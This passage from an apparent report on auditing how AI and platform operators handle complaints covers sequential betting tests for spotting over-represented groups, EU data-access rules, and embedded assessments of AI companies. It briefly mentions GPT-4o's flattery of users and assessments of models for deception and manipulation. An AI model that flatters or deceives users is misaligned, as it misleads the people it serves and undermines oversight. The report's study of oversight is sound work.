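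Reports arrive one at a time, and repeating an ordinary significance test after each one greatly increases the risk of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use tests that remain valid however often the administrator checks the results. In one of these tests, an imaginary gambler for each group starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that offer no expected profit unless the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. The test flags the group if the gambler's money reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted risk of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% risk, that threshold is $290.

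The researchers first applied their tests to real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the factor chosen. Those flags would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, between 8 May and 6 June, which fits the vaccine's authorisation for 12- to 15-year-olds around 10 May. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for, so the result shows how quickly the tests can identify an affected group once someone suspects a particular harm.

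They then used American mortgage data from 2019 with simulated reports, because no reporting system existed. They counted it as harm when an applicant was refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table shows the average results of the betting test over 100 runs, with a low and a high threshold for over-representation.

| Who was most likely to report | Reports before first alarm, threshold 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, threshold 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
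|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The higher threshold found groups at greater risk but needed many more reports, and one run in the top row raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. It flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 when the threshold was 1.6 and people with poor finances reported most. Those groups were over-represented among the reports but hardly more likely than average to suffer the harm.

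An organised campaign could distort the tests' results in the same way by encouraging one group to report more. The tests would also miss a fault that affected everyone equally, as GPT-4o's flattery may have done, because no group would stand out. They are most useful for identifying an issue that an operator could add to the trial. A later fall in the group's share of reports would be weak evidence that the fault had been fixed, because its members might have given up reporting.

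### Who could check the results

Outsiders can measure recurrence and persistence in a chatbot with little help from its developer. If the developer published a list of admitted faults, anyone could ask each later version similar questions. Retesting a moderation system is harder, because testers may have to post material that gets their accounts suspended. Outsiders would need the operator's internal records to check the linked share or the 200-issue trial.

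Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get some of these records from the largest platforms and search engines. They can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) lists examples of what they might request, including A/B test results, archives of moderated content and changelogs for moderation systems. The list omits complaint records, but it is not exhaustive, and researchers could argue that complaint records show whether a platform's measures against wrongful removals work.

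The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to pass a request to the platform, and can take longer if it gives reasons. The platform cannot automatically refuse on commercial grounds, but it can object that the data do not exist. A platform that never recorded which complaints led to which changes would have no record of this to provide. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not require a platform to run an experiment for them.

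The process opened in October 2025 and has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained access. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their own request was rejected and advise later applicants.

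Researchers have had more success with public data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to publicly available data, including posts. Such data could help testers find new examples of a known fault, but they do not include the platform's record of complaints.

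AI companies have recently let outside assessors see more of their internal work, mainly to study the dangers of advanced models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial work focuses on models "during training and internal use". Complaints from the public concern released models, so they appear to fall outside that focus.

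With a company's agreement, an outside assessor who had access similar to an employee's could trace a sample of upheld complaints through the company's engineering records. The nonprofit evaluator METR has this kind of access at Anthropic, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's task as assessing risks and does not mention complaint handling. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on them, and model alignment.

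Publishing the evidence could be difficult too. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A similarly redacted audit of complaint handling might include a recurrence rate but omit the test cases others would need to check it.

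Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its work as one of OpenAI's four assessors. From early December 2026, the nonprofit's staff have six weeks to review selected tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and any that OpenAI refused, so if it asked for complaint records, the public would at least learn whether OpenAI had refused.
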